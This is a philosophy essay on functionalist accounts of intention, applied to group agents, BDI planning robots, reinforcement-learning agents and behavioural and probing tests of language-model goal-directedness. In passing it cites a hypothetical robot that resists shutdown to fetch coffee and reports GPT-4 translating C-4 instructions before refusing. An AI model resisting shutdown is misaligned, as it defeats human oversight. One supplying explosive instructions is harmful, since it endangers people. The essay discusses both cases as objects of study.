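An interpretationist could call the intentions indeterminate, but Strohmaier answers that five witnesses would give the same account. The best reply is to let the interpreter use what happened in the meeting as evidence. *Explaining collective agency* defends an interpretationism of this kind, which takes account of the members' own mental states. Strohmaier objects in advance that such a view is no longer interestingly different from functionalism. That objection doesn't show that the view is false, and the two views still differ. A functionalist needs some state that plays the role of an intention, while this interpretationist needs only an overall interpretation that makes the best sense of the group's behavior and its members' mental states.

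The example also uses "intend" in a broad sense. The two intentions take effect as soon as they exist, so they prompt no search for means, rule out no other options and never have to persist through a change of circumstances. They resemble official declarations more than the plan to open a shop. Strohmaier could say that they belong to a type of state that *typically* performs these functions, but someone who follows Bratman might doubt that the committees intended anything.

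List now treats successful interpretation as good evidence of agency, but not as what makes something an agent. Strohmaier's case does not undermine that view. It also does not help us choose between role and realizer functionalism, since both require an inner state.

### A nation and an economy

*Functionalism and qualia* explains that Ned Block worried that functionalists attribute minds too widely, a fault he called liberalism, the opposite of chauvinism. In the text that *The China Brain* reproduces, Block first imagines a system run by little men, each with one simple task. For example, when a posted card reads "G" and the light for input 17 comes on, one man presses output button 191 and changes the card to "M". Together, the men carry out the table of instructions that describes a particular human mind. Block then gives the job to the people of China, about a billion at the time, who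 run an artificial body by radio for an hour. If functionalism is true, the nation would seem to have that person's mental states, including pain.

Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, discusses Paul and Patricia Churchland's reply that matching the complexity of a mind would take at least 10^30,000,000 little men, too many for our intuitions about them to carry much weight. That figure applies to Block's design, in which each person handles one entry in a table. In List's description, each person imitates one neuron, and a human brain has fewer than a hundred billion neurons.

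Block's example is mainly an objection to functionalism about feelings, and it is much weaker against functionalism about intentions. Suppose the artificial body set off for the 7:40 train and changed course when the platform changed. It would not be absurd to say that the system running the body intended to catch the train, even if the system felt nothing, since Ruth keeps her intention while she is asleep.

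Economies are a harder case. In the same article, Block imagined a rich man who takes over Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances so that their states relate to each other as his mental states do, with flows of money in place of perception and action. Hardly anyone would say that Bolivia's economy then has his intentions.

A very coarse role specification has this problem even without the rich man. Such a specification counted the coffee machine as having an intention, and it would also count full order books in June as an intention to produce goods in July. Bratman's list excludes both. It also excludes Strohmaier's example, in which someone predicts what humanity will do by ascribing to it an intention to warm the planet, because no state of humanity makes people search for better ways to warm it.

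But the rich man's economy copies his whole pattern of states, so adding more jobs to the list won't exclude it. Functionalists would have to say what the inputs and outputs are. They could require that an intention to catch a train respond to news about trains and tend to get someone or something onto one. Block warned that such requirements lead back to chauvinism, and they would if they mentioned eyes and legs. Requirements stated in terms of trains exclude the economy but still admit the Martian. The bakery's plan meets the matching requirement because it responds to actual rents and ends in an actual lease.

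Realizer functionalism adds little protection against attributing intentions to economies. On the individual version, whichever financial state plays the role in Bolivia's economy is an intention there. The population version gives the same answer if the economy's population consists of economies arranged in the same way. Only the human-only version seems to exclude both the economy and the nation, and even it may fail to exclude the nation. If every citizen does exactly what a neuron does, one description could cover both the nation and a brain, as one covered Lewis's two calculators. A realizer functionalist who insists that the description mention neurons excludes the nation, but also excludes the Martian and the bakery. So both role and realizer functionalists have to rely on the role specification to exclude economies. A realizer functionalist can add that the economy's "intention" would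 be a different state from a person's.

### Social and electronic hardware

List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social rather than electronic. Both companies and AI systems combine inputs from several sources, revise what they accept when they get new information, and have to be reasonably consistent as a whole. On this view, an agent's hardware can be biological, electronic or social.

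List also points out where the parallel fails. A company's attitudes depend on those of its members, who are parts of it, while an AI system's designers only cause it to be the way it is. Once running, the system may need hardly any human involvement. The voting results have no counterpart for such a system, but List thinks none is needed, because nobody would expect a machine's attitudes to be made up of its designers' attitudes.

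Companies also differ from machines in that their members can already reason about right and wrong, so a company may get its ability to answer for its conduct from them. List replies that a machine could acquire that ability in another way. He also expects companies and machines to differ in their capacity for consciousness. He thinks companies are unlikely ever to process information in the tightly integrated way that a mammal's cortex does, but that future computers built like brains might.

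The most important difference for attributing intentions is what realizes the plan. The bakery's plan consists partly of its members' beliefs and intentions, so it has the mental background that Bratman appealed to. A planning program has no members, so its stored plans can count as intentions only if they don't need such a background or the program has one of its own.

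## A program written to store and keep intentions

Bratman's account of what intentions do has also been used to design machines. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988) specifies the parts of a program that stores its own intentions. Anyone with access to such a program can print and read its stored plans, whereas neuroscientists have to search for N.

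The design addresses the problem that reasoning takes time. An ideal agent could work out at every instant which action has the best expected result. While a real agent is working this out, the world may change and undermine the assumptions it started from. Most planning programs of the period worked out a complete plan in advance and made no allowance for such changes. Bratman and colleagues proposed that an agent's existing plans should limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

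### An errand, step by step

A delivery robot on a university campus might run such a program. One morning its store contains two plans it has adopted, one to take lunch to a laboratory between 1:00 and 1:30 and the other to bring a customer a certain novel by five. A separate plan library holds recipes, such as how to buy something in a shop, which the robot may never use. The plan for the novel is partial, since it includes the end but not yet the means. Some earlier programs also produced partial plans, but only as a step towards complete ones. This robot can start acting on a plan before filling in the details.

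The means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete each unfinished plan. It can run at any time but must do so before it is too late to carry out the plan. For the novel, it proposes borrowing a copy from the library at 1:15 or buying one at the bookshop at 11:00 or 3:00.

Each proposal then goes to the compatibility filter, which compares it with the stored plans. The library visit clashes with the lunch delivery, so the filter rejects the visit. Filtering has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. Checking whether two times overlap takes little enough. Some quick filters will make mistakes, letting through options that clash or blocking some that don't.

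Deliberation weighs the options that survive. Here it picks three o'clock, when the bookshop is quiet, and adds a new intention to the store.

At 2:30 the robot receives a message that at three a stall across the campus will sell the same novel for 2 dollars less. A component called the opportunity analyzer turns this message into a new option. The robot can't be in both places at three, so the filter rejects the stall. But a filter override runs alongside the filter, with a list of conditions under which the program should consider an option even if it clashes with a plan. Suppose one condition is a saving of at least 10 dollars. The stall doesn't meet it, so the robot never compares the stall with the shop.

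Ten minutes later the seller takes another 10 dollars off. Buying from the stall still conflicts with the plan, but the lower price now triggers the override, so the program deliberates about whether to keep its intention to go to the bookshop. It may still choose the bookshop, perhaps because the stall's copy has pages missing. If it chooses the stall, it replaces that intention but keeps the larger plan to deliver the novel.

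The designer has to decide how easily the override should be triggered. Bratman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display. If Rosie arrives to find that someone has merely turned the contrast down, it should reconsider. If the old tube can be repaired, comparing repair with replacement may take more time than the slightly better option justifies. In another case, Rosie ignores a spare tube that is slightly better than the one it brought. Deliberation would have changed its plan but also kept it from more important work, so ignoring the spare was right. Bratman's theatregoer, who goes in despite the higher price, is in much the same position. No setting avoids every mistake, because making the override harder to trigger reduces the time wasted on reconsidering but also causes the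 robot to miss more opportunities.

### Choice with commitment

The architecture says which parts a program should have, but it does not define intention. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), proposed a definition in formal logic, as part of a theory meant both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. It has two steps, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) set out in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. The first defines a persistent goal:

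P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p)]

Here x is an agent and p is something that could come true. The sign ≡ means "is equivalent to", ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always". An agent has p as a persistent goal if it meets three conditions:

- It has chosen that p will be true later, which means not now but eventually.
- It believes that p is not true now.
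- If it ever gives up this choice, it will first have come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

The second step defines intending to perform an action a:

INTEND(x, a) ≡ P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark means that the condition before it holds at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". So the robot intends to buy the novel if it has a persistent goal of having bought it immediately after believing that it was about to buy it. Without the belief condition, an agent could fulfil its intention to ring a bell by accidentally bumping into it.

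On this definition, an intention is a pattern of beliefs and choices over time, and a program could show that pattern without storing intentions separately. The third condition also concerns what the agent does later. If Ruth decided on Monday to catch the train and forgot overnight, the definition implies that she never intended to catch it. A functionalist can avoid this by requiring only that agents *typically* keep the choice until one of the two beliefs arises, as the small theory of her intention did.

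The delivery robot has a similar problem. If it goes to the stall, it gives up on buying the novel at the bookshop, although it has not yet done so and still could. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff describe an agent that meets the third condition as fanatically committed. They contrast this with relativized commitment, which an agent can give up when its reason for the goal no longer holds. Cohen and Levesque also allowed this kind of commitment. The robot's commitment to the bookshop is relativized, because it depends on no much cheaper copy being available elsewhere.

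The computer scientist Munindar Singh found further faults in the theory in 1992. An agent that has just rung an alarm believes it has just rung it, so it fails the second condition and can't intend to ring it again at once. Creel and colleagues answer that people intend actions for the sake of outcomes. A lumberjack's second chop is meant to make a deeper cut than the first, and a second ring is meant to warn whoever is within earshot by then. Singh also showed that, given the theory's other assumptions, some persistent goals would have to come true even if the agent did nothing about them. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever.

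These faults would be hard to spot in a list like Bratman's, because it leaves words such as "resists" and "settles" undefined. A formal role specification is easier to test, but it can exclude ordinary intentions by accident.

Programs that represent beliefs, desires and intentions separately became known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems. Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987), in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, had already described a mobile robot of this kind, which could start moving with its plans only partly worked out. Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain that beliefs represent the system's information, desires its motivation, and intentions the results of its deliberation.

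Later designers treated Cohen and Levesque's third condition as one of several possible rules for when an agent may drop an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible, which matches the original condition. An open-minded agent can drop the intention when it no longer has the goal. Programming languages do not always enforce any of these rules. AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI language, lets a program drop a whole intention when it can't carry out one of the steps.

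### What the label proves

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against reading too much into the names programmers choose. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his complaint about researchers who give programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. Someone who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood anything, a test that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) also quotes.

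His warning applies to BDI systems. A program could work out the best action from scratch every minute and copy the result into a list called INTENTIONS, which no other part of the program reads. An inspector who found the list might think the program had intentions, but deleting the list would not change what the program did.

Functionalists can accept McDermott's point, because the name of a state is no part of its functional role. They can also say what would prove a programmer innocent. Suppose that at two o'clock, before any news of the stall, someone makes one of these changes to the delivery robot:

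| Change | What should happen if the stored record plays the intention role |
|---|---|
| Rename the store "G0034" throughout the program | Nothing |
| Delete the record of the bookshop trip | The robot starts looking again for a way to get the novel, and the filter no longer rejects other errands at three |
| Change "three" to "four" in the record | The robot goes at four, and the filter rejects errands that clash with four instead |
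| Keep the record but switch off the filter | The robot considers the stall even for a saving of 2 dollars |

A program that passes all four tests has a state that does much of what an intention does, whatever the state is called. The brain-scanning experiments lack this kind of evidence.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports an experiment close to the last test, using Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. She tested 14 filter strengths at 11 rates of change in the grid, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its current plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it perceived. More committed agents tended to score higher. The gap between the most and least committed agents was largest at intermediate rates of change and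 statistically significant except in the slowest and fastest worlds. In the slowest worlds there is usually time to reconsider, and in the fastest both agents fail at nearly all their tasks.

So the filter affected what the agents achieved, but Pollack varied the filtering strategy as a whole and measured the overall score. To show that a particular record was an intention to fill a particular hole, she would have had to change that record and see what the agent did about that hole.

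### Locating the realizer

Even in a program that people wrote, identifying which state is the realizer takes some care. The record of the bookshop trip, like the bakery's minutes, has no effect unless something uses it, so the best candidate is the record as stored in a program that uses it to filter options and look for means.

The computer may also move the record to another part of its memory, or save it to disk overnight and load it in the morning. Different physical components then store it, although the robot's plan has not changed. A realizer functionalist who identified the intention with a charge in particular memory cells would have to say that one intention had replaced another. A more natural description of the realizer is the contents of whichever location the program uses as its plan store. Lewis described his two calculators similarly, by referring to the register that the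 switch selects. Programs already have a description at the right level, because programmers wrote the code in those terms.

### The whole role or part of it

As the errand shows, the 1988 design covers the first four of Bratman's five jobs. A designer fixes the conditions for reconsidering in advance, but this doesn't count against the program, since Bratman thinks people also rely mostly on habit to settle when to reconsider.

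The program does the fifth job, controlling conduct, less completely. Bratman and colleagues specified only the part of the agent that reasons about what to do and left open how it should monitor its plans as its beliefs change. Without this monitoring, a robot might drive to the bookshop at three even though its own records listed the shop as closed. They also mention that people use their plans as premises. Someone who plans to attend a meeting can usually assume, when making other plans, that they will be there. They mostly set this function aside, but a designer could add it by letting the robot promise the customer the novel for 3:30.

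Bridewell argues in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems* that "belief", "desire" and "intention" are "not nearly as rich" in BDI systems as in everyday psychology. Drawing on experiments by Malle and Knobe, he says that people expect skill and awareness. A beginner who hits the bullseye once and then misses twice was probably lucky. Amelia means to donate her old coat but can't find it, and she doesn't know that it is already in the box she takes to the donation centre. These examples are about whether someone *did* something intentionally. The beginner still intended to hit the bullseye, and Amelia still intended to donate the coat, so neither example shows that the robot lacks an intention.

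Bridewell's remarks about guidance and attention are more relevant. We expect a driver whose usual road is blocked to find another, and a robot that can't open a door to look for help or another way round. Intentions also affect what people notice. If we know someone's plan, we can predict which objects and events will matter to them, but a BDI system may show no such connection. If the delivery robot passed the novel in another shop's window without registering it, its plan would have less effect on what it noticed than Ruth's would. I would put guidance in the role specification, since it is part of controlling conduct. Attention is less clear, because a program that checked everything it saw against its plans would not need to select what to look at.

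The robot also needs something that plays the roles of belief and desire, because functionalists define these together with intention. McDermott's question applies again to a store called BELIEFS, and the same kind of test can be used to answer it. If new information changes the entry for the bookshop's opening hours, and the robot then changes its route, the entry plays some of the role of a belief. Desires are harder to find in a robot that is given its tasks. In the 1988 design, though, a desire can outlast a failed plan and lead to further deliberation when an opportunity comes up, and an investigator could test for that too. This background of beliefs and desires is much thinner than Ruth's, but it belongs to the robot itself, whereas the bakery's is spread over its members.

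Suppose that the robot has monitoring and passes these tests. It then meets Bratman's list, though only for errands, and fails a list that also requires human patterns of attention. The two kinds of functionalism give these verdicts:

| View | If Bratman's list defines the role | If the role also requires human patterns of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Role functionalism | The robot intends to buy the novel, and shares with Ruth the property of having a state that plays the role | No intention |
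| Realizer, human-only | An intention only if one description covers the robot's record and the human realizer | The same condition, which is now harder to meet |
| Realizer, by population | The record is an intention if such records typically play the role in programs of this kind | No intention, if the other programs also lack this kind of attention |
| Realizer, by individual | The record is the robot's intention | No intention |

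Apart from the human-only version, the views differ much less from each other than the two columns do. Anyone who denies that this robot intends to buy the novel will usually have to argue about what intentions do, not just point out that the intention is a data structure. A robot that only sometimes notices relevant things may fall between the columns, on the vague boundary Lewis allowed for.

The views would differ again over a faulty copy of the program, as they did over Otto and over Lewis's faulty calculator. Suppose a bug stops one robot's program from reading its plan store. The store still contains "buy the novel at three", but the robot stays in its charging bay. It intends to buy the novel according to the population version but not the individual one. An engineer might still say that the robot is "supposed to" be buying a novel, which is true in the sense that its designers wanted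 it to, whether or not the robot intends anything.

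## Artificial agents judged by how they act

The delivery robot's designers wrote its plan store, so they knew where to look for its intentions. Many other artificial agents learn how to act and have no component labelled "intentions". Investigators usually start by observing how such an agent's behaviour changes when they change something in its surroundings.

### Learning which action pays

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation and takes an action, and a reward function chosen by its designers returns a number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, a function from situations to actions, so that the agent earns more reward. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, point out that the policy stays fixed once training ends, so the agent just looks up which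 action to take.

Model-free agents learn only how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Model-based agents also have a model of what their actions lead to, so they can predict the consequences of an action before taking it.

A two-stage task can distinguish model-free from model-based agents. Suppose the left door leads to a red room 70% of the time and to a blue room otherwise, while the right door does the reverse. An agent goes left, ends up in the blue room by chance and finds a prize. A model-free agent becomes more likely to go left again, because going left was rewarded. A model-based agent becomes more likely to go right, because the right door usually leads to the blue room. In *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, David Barack and Daniel Burnston treat this sensitivity to where each door usually leads as evidence that an agent is planning.

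### Habits without a model

Ashton and Franklin argue that even a model-free agent can have the kind of intentions people have when they act from habit. They compare its policy to System 1, Daniel Kahneman's name for quick, effortless thinking, and note that philosophers often count habitual actions as intentional. They then apply the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent's reward function supplies something like a want. If an action led to the rewarded result during training, the agent became more likely to choose that action, which looks a little like acting on a belief.

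Ashton and Franklin themselves worry that this may be "stretching belief too far", which seems right. Suppose a model-free delivery robot has learned to turn left for the bookshop because trips there earned reward. It has stored something like "turning left here is worth 8", which contains no information about the shop or the novel. If the shop closes for good, a robot with a model can stop going as soon as it learns of the closure. The model-free robot keeps going until enough wasted trips have lowered the number, and if its training is over, it never stops. Functionalists define belief partly by how it combines with different goals. A belief that the shop sells novels would also help a robot that wanted to avoid novels, but a number that mixes facts with rewards can't be reused for a different goal.

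As an alternative, Ashton and Franklin turn to a test from Duff, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. Some model-free agents estimate future reward, so they could register a kind of disappointment when they receive less than expected. But the shortfall is a single number, so the robot could detect that the trip brought less reward than expected but not whether the novel was missing or the customer was out.

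The comparison with habit also has problems. Markus Schlosser, the philosopher Ashton and Franklin rely on, requires the agent to consciously intend the action or to have consciously formed a relevant intention earlier. Someone who locks the front door without thinking did at some point decide to lock it, but the robot never decided to go to the bookshop. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues also call key parts of the match between habits and model-free learning "tenuous".

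Ashton and Franklin conclude that model-free agents may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained them. This may be enough for a court that wants to know what a system was trained to achieve, but it is less useful to a functionalist, who needs a current state of the agent that plays the role of an intention. Judged by Bratman's list, the model-free robot has a policy that controls its conduct, but nothing in it searches for means or filters out conflicting options. The habit argument is more convincing as a claim that the robot does some things intentionally. Bratman's video game example showed that an agent can do something intentionally without intending to do exactly that thing.

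### Planning before intending

Model-based agents are better candidates, but Barack and Burnston think these agents are hard to reconcile with Bratman's claims that an intention ends deliberation and that the agent works out the means afterwards. They propose that planning is the simulation of outcomes from future decisions, using a model of the environment. An agent simulates a series of actions to calculate its value, and decides by that same calculation. Planning is therefore deliberation, and an intention can at best form at the same time. The agent also chooses ends and means together, because every series it compares already contains the means. For example, someone who reaches for a drink chooses the drink and the path of the arm in one process.

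Thor Grünbaum (2026), in *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, defends intentions about the future against accounts of this kind. In his example, someone has to do something unpleasant before Friday and could put it off on any day from Monday to Thursday, although the risk that something will get in the way keeps growing. People can plan to do such a thing early in the week and then do it. He considers three explanations from reinforcement learning:

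- Acting early shows that the task was not really costly, compared with the other options.
- The person calculates the growing risk and adopts a higher-level rule for controlling their choices.
- The person simulates acting early, and this helps them treat the whole series of steps as one unit.

Grünbaum finds all three explanations inadequate. In each, a decision is always about the next step, and memory only supplies facts and values for making it. He thinks memory must also preserve a commitment that the person doesn't re-evaluate at every new choice. His case is strongest against the first explanation, which can't distinguish resisting a temptation from not feeling one. The second is harder to dismiss. If the higher-level rule keeps the person from reopening the question on Tuesday, it does much of what an intention does, and a functionalist could count it as the intention's realizer.

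Frederik Junker's *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) combines the two approaches. Junker suggests that a standing intention removes inconsistent options before the agent computes their value, as the compatibility filter does in the 1988 design. A mechanism that compared options only by value could not do this, since the agent might value an excluded option highly. Junker adds that the filter can change while the agent is not deliberating. As memories lose detail, a commitment to one job may become a commitment to a kind of career, which no longer rules out a similar job elsewhere.

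What an agent does with the result of a simulation matters more for attributing intentions than whether it chooses ends or means first. A stored route plays most of the roles Bratman assigns to intentions if the agent plans other errands around it and ignores slightly better routes, even if the agent chose the destination and the route together. An agent that simulates everything afresh at each step and discards the result still plans, but none of its plans resist reconsideration.

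### A definition based on what the agent would do otherwise

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention *with which* an agent acts without requiring a plan store. For example, someone may water plants with the intention of making them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, the person would no longer have a reason to water them. In general, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action at least as good for the agent.

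The formal version uses a causal model containing the agent's decision, the things it might affect and the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is for it. Let π be the policy the agent follows and O the outcome in question. In slightly simplified notation, the agent intentionally causes O if O belongs to a set of outcomes Y for which

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as it would be under π in settings W]

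and no smaller Y or W would do. The symbols mean the following:

- E[U | π] is the utility the agent can expect from π.
- π′ is some other policy that the agent could have followed.
- W is a set of settings, that is, ways in which matters of chance might turn out. It has to include the actual one.

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 6 and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage then gives him a net value of 10 − 6 = 4. To find out what he intends, we ask how well he would do by leaving the garage alone if certain outcomes happened anyway.

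| Guaranteed outcome | Bob's utility if he starts no fire | At least 4? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| He gets the payment | 10 | Yes, so he intends to get it |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | No |
| Both | 10 | Yes, but the payment alone is enough |

The last row shows why Y has to be as small as possible. Otherwise any side effect could count as intended if it were bundled with the payment.

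The set Y sometimes needs more than one member, because people can act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity at a cost of 5, and gains 4 from helping people, 4 from looking generous and 4 from a tax deduction. Donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7 to her. If she were guaranteed one of these benefits whether or not she donated, keeping her money would be worth only 4, but with any two guaranteed it would be worth 8, and she would keep it. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because it is not in any such pair.

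The settings W exclude lucky results. A video app that earns reward when people watch may also earn it when someone falls asleep with a video playing. If the app cannot affect whether people fall asleep, it does not intentionally cause that viewing, however much reward it earns.

The definition also counts means as intended. If a robot resists being switched off because it has to in order to fetch coffee, it intends to resist. But the definition leaves out much of Bratman's list, and Ward and colleagues distinguish their subject from intentions for the future. The definition also seems to imply, contrary to Bratman, that the player of the two linked video games intends to hit the first target, since in the settings where he hits it, that hit is what makes playing worthwhile.

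### Testing trained agents

Applying this definition directly requires knowing the agent's own causal model and utility, which are hard to find in a trained network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome changes its policy, again with the smallest possible sets. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better.

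Ward and colleagues applied this version to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was placed directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent had trained on levels with the coin in many different places. It stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, which Ward and colleagues took to show that it intended to get the coin. On levels with the coin at the far right, the two agents could have looked equally interested in it.

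Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended aspirin. They took this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 intended to make the user seek medical help. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit, stopped once the user had said the word, and continued if the user said "apple" instead.

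A further test gave a less plausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised this all along but refused because the new wording shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The experimenters could fix an outcome only by mentioning it in the prompt, and that wording can affect the reply in other ways, so the same doubt applies to the ambulance case.

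Ward and colleagues note that their approach assumes the observer's causal model matches the agent's and the observer can make enough changes to the environment. Checking every smaller set of outcomes is infeasible in practice. It can be hard to say when a language model's reply has changed enough to count as a new policy, so they counted any difference in meaning as one. They also consider it unclear how far language models use a causal model in a consistently optimal way.

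They acknowledge that the behavioural version may attribute intent to a very broad range of systems. If a changed output is enough, a thermostat passes, because it stops heating when someone else warms the room. A coffee machine with a timer fails, because it brews at seven even if the pot is already full. A model-free agent could also pass if its training had covered enough situations. So the test can show which outcomes an agent's behaviour depends on, but passing it doesn't show that the agent has beliefs or makes plans. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a graded measure, an "intention quotient", for judging afterwards whether an agent that caused harm acted intentionally.

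### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with an analysis of the model's internal representations. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, received a text map of a square grid and had to reach a goal by moving up, down, left or right, one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two points. They used ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and the agent tried each grid ten times.

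The researchers compared every move with those of an optimal policy. The agent made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the agent was not just favouring one direction or corner.

The walls made a larger difference. On open grids all of the agent's moves were optimal, but in mazes only 66.6% were. An agent can cross an open grid optimally by always moving closer to the goal, without planning a route. In a maze this rule often leads to a dead end, and in a corridor with two ways to go, a guess is right half the time. The agent therefore did worst in mazes, where success would have been the best evidence of planning.

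A test with keys and doors was much like Ward and colleagues'. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it picked up the key in only 17% of attempts, which suggests that it had mostly been collecting the key as a means of reaching the goal. But 75% of its non-optimal moves on those grids went towards the useless key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

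To see what the model represented, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted what was in each cell of the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason in writing. The better of two kinds of probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It usually found the agent and the goal but also gave those labels to neighbouring cells, and it was poor at finding walls. Even on the largest grids, its top prediction for the position of the agent or goal was on average less than two steps off.

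The researchers then asked whether the agent's moves made sense on the decoded map.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open floor) | 100% | 94.6% | No wrong moves |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise map of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. Functionalists need this kind of evidence because it relates a belief-like state and a goal to an action. However, some wrong moves would fit the decoded map by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often two are optimal.

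The agent's behaviour also did not fully match the internal evidence. On average, its moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (86.9% against 82.5%), so the model probably had information about the grid that the probe missed. The researchers attribute the gap to using only the single most likely cell for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate cells, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more candidates also makes a match easier.

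Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time from the model's activity before the written reasoning and 66.5% from the activity after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. From the activity before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Longer sequences were harder to predict after the reasoning than before it. The 0.1% baseline is probably too low, because real routes often repeat the same move and a probe can learn this. Even so, the results suggest that the model roughly represented its next few moves before it wrote anything.

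The evidence is weakest on whether the map that the probes read causes the model's moves. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the grid and transferred the resulting activity into the original run. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. So, as with the brain scans of people choosing to add or subtract, nobody has shown that the state the classifier read produced the action. Researchers have had more success showing such a link for words that a language model plans ahead.

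None of the grid tests shows whether the agent commits to a route. Someone could test this by opening a slightly shorter path when the agent is halfway along its route and seeing whether it switches.

### A machine that only looks things up

Better behavioural tests would still leave a problem that Block (1981) raised in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a machine that holds a perfectly sensible conversation without thinking. According to *Blockhead (thought experiment)*, a conversation of limited length can open with only finitely many sentences, and each has only finitely many sensible replies. In principle, programmers could therefore list every sensible conversation in advance. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line.

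Block used the machine to argue against the view that intelligence is just a capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. He held that some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them all up, involve no intelligence. He did not require intelligent beings to process information as people do, because he thought that would be chauvinism.

In a smaller example, a table with 49 × 49 = 2,401 entries could give the best move for every combination of position and goal on one particular 7 by 7 grid. A machine with this table would never make a mistake. It would also seem to pass Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, since moving the goal would change what it does. Yet nothing in it represents the route as a whole. Each entry gives the move for only one case, and changing an entry affects only that case, unlike changing a record in the delivery robot's plan store.

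Matching behaviour may therefore not satisfy even role functionalism. The small theory of Ruth's intention required three states that cause one another in certain ways. The table produces the right output for each input but has no separate states for the goal, the layout and the plan. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) say that so far as such systems really lack minds like ours, they also lack the right functional similarities to us. A simpler theory, which they call input-output functionalism, would count the machine as having a mind, just as anything that makes signals bigger counts as an amplifier, however it does so.

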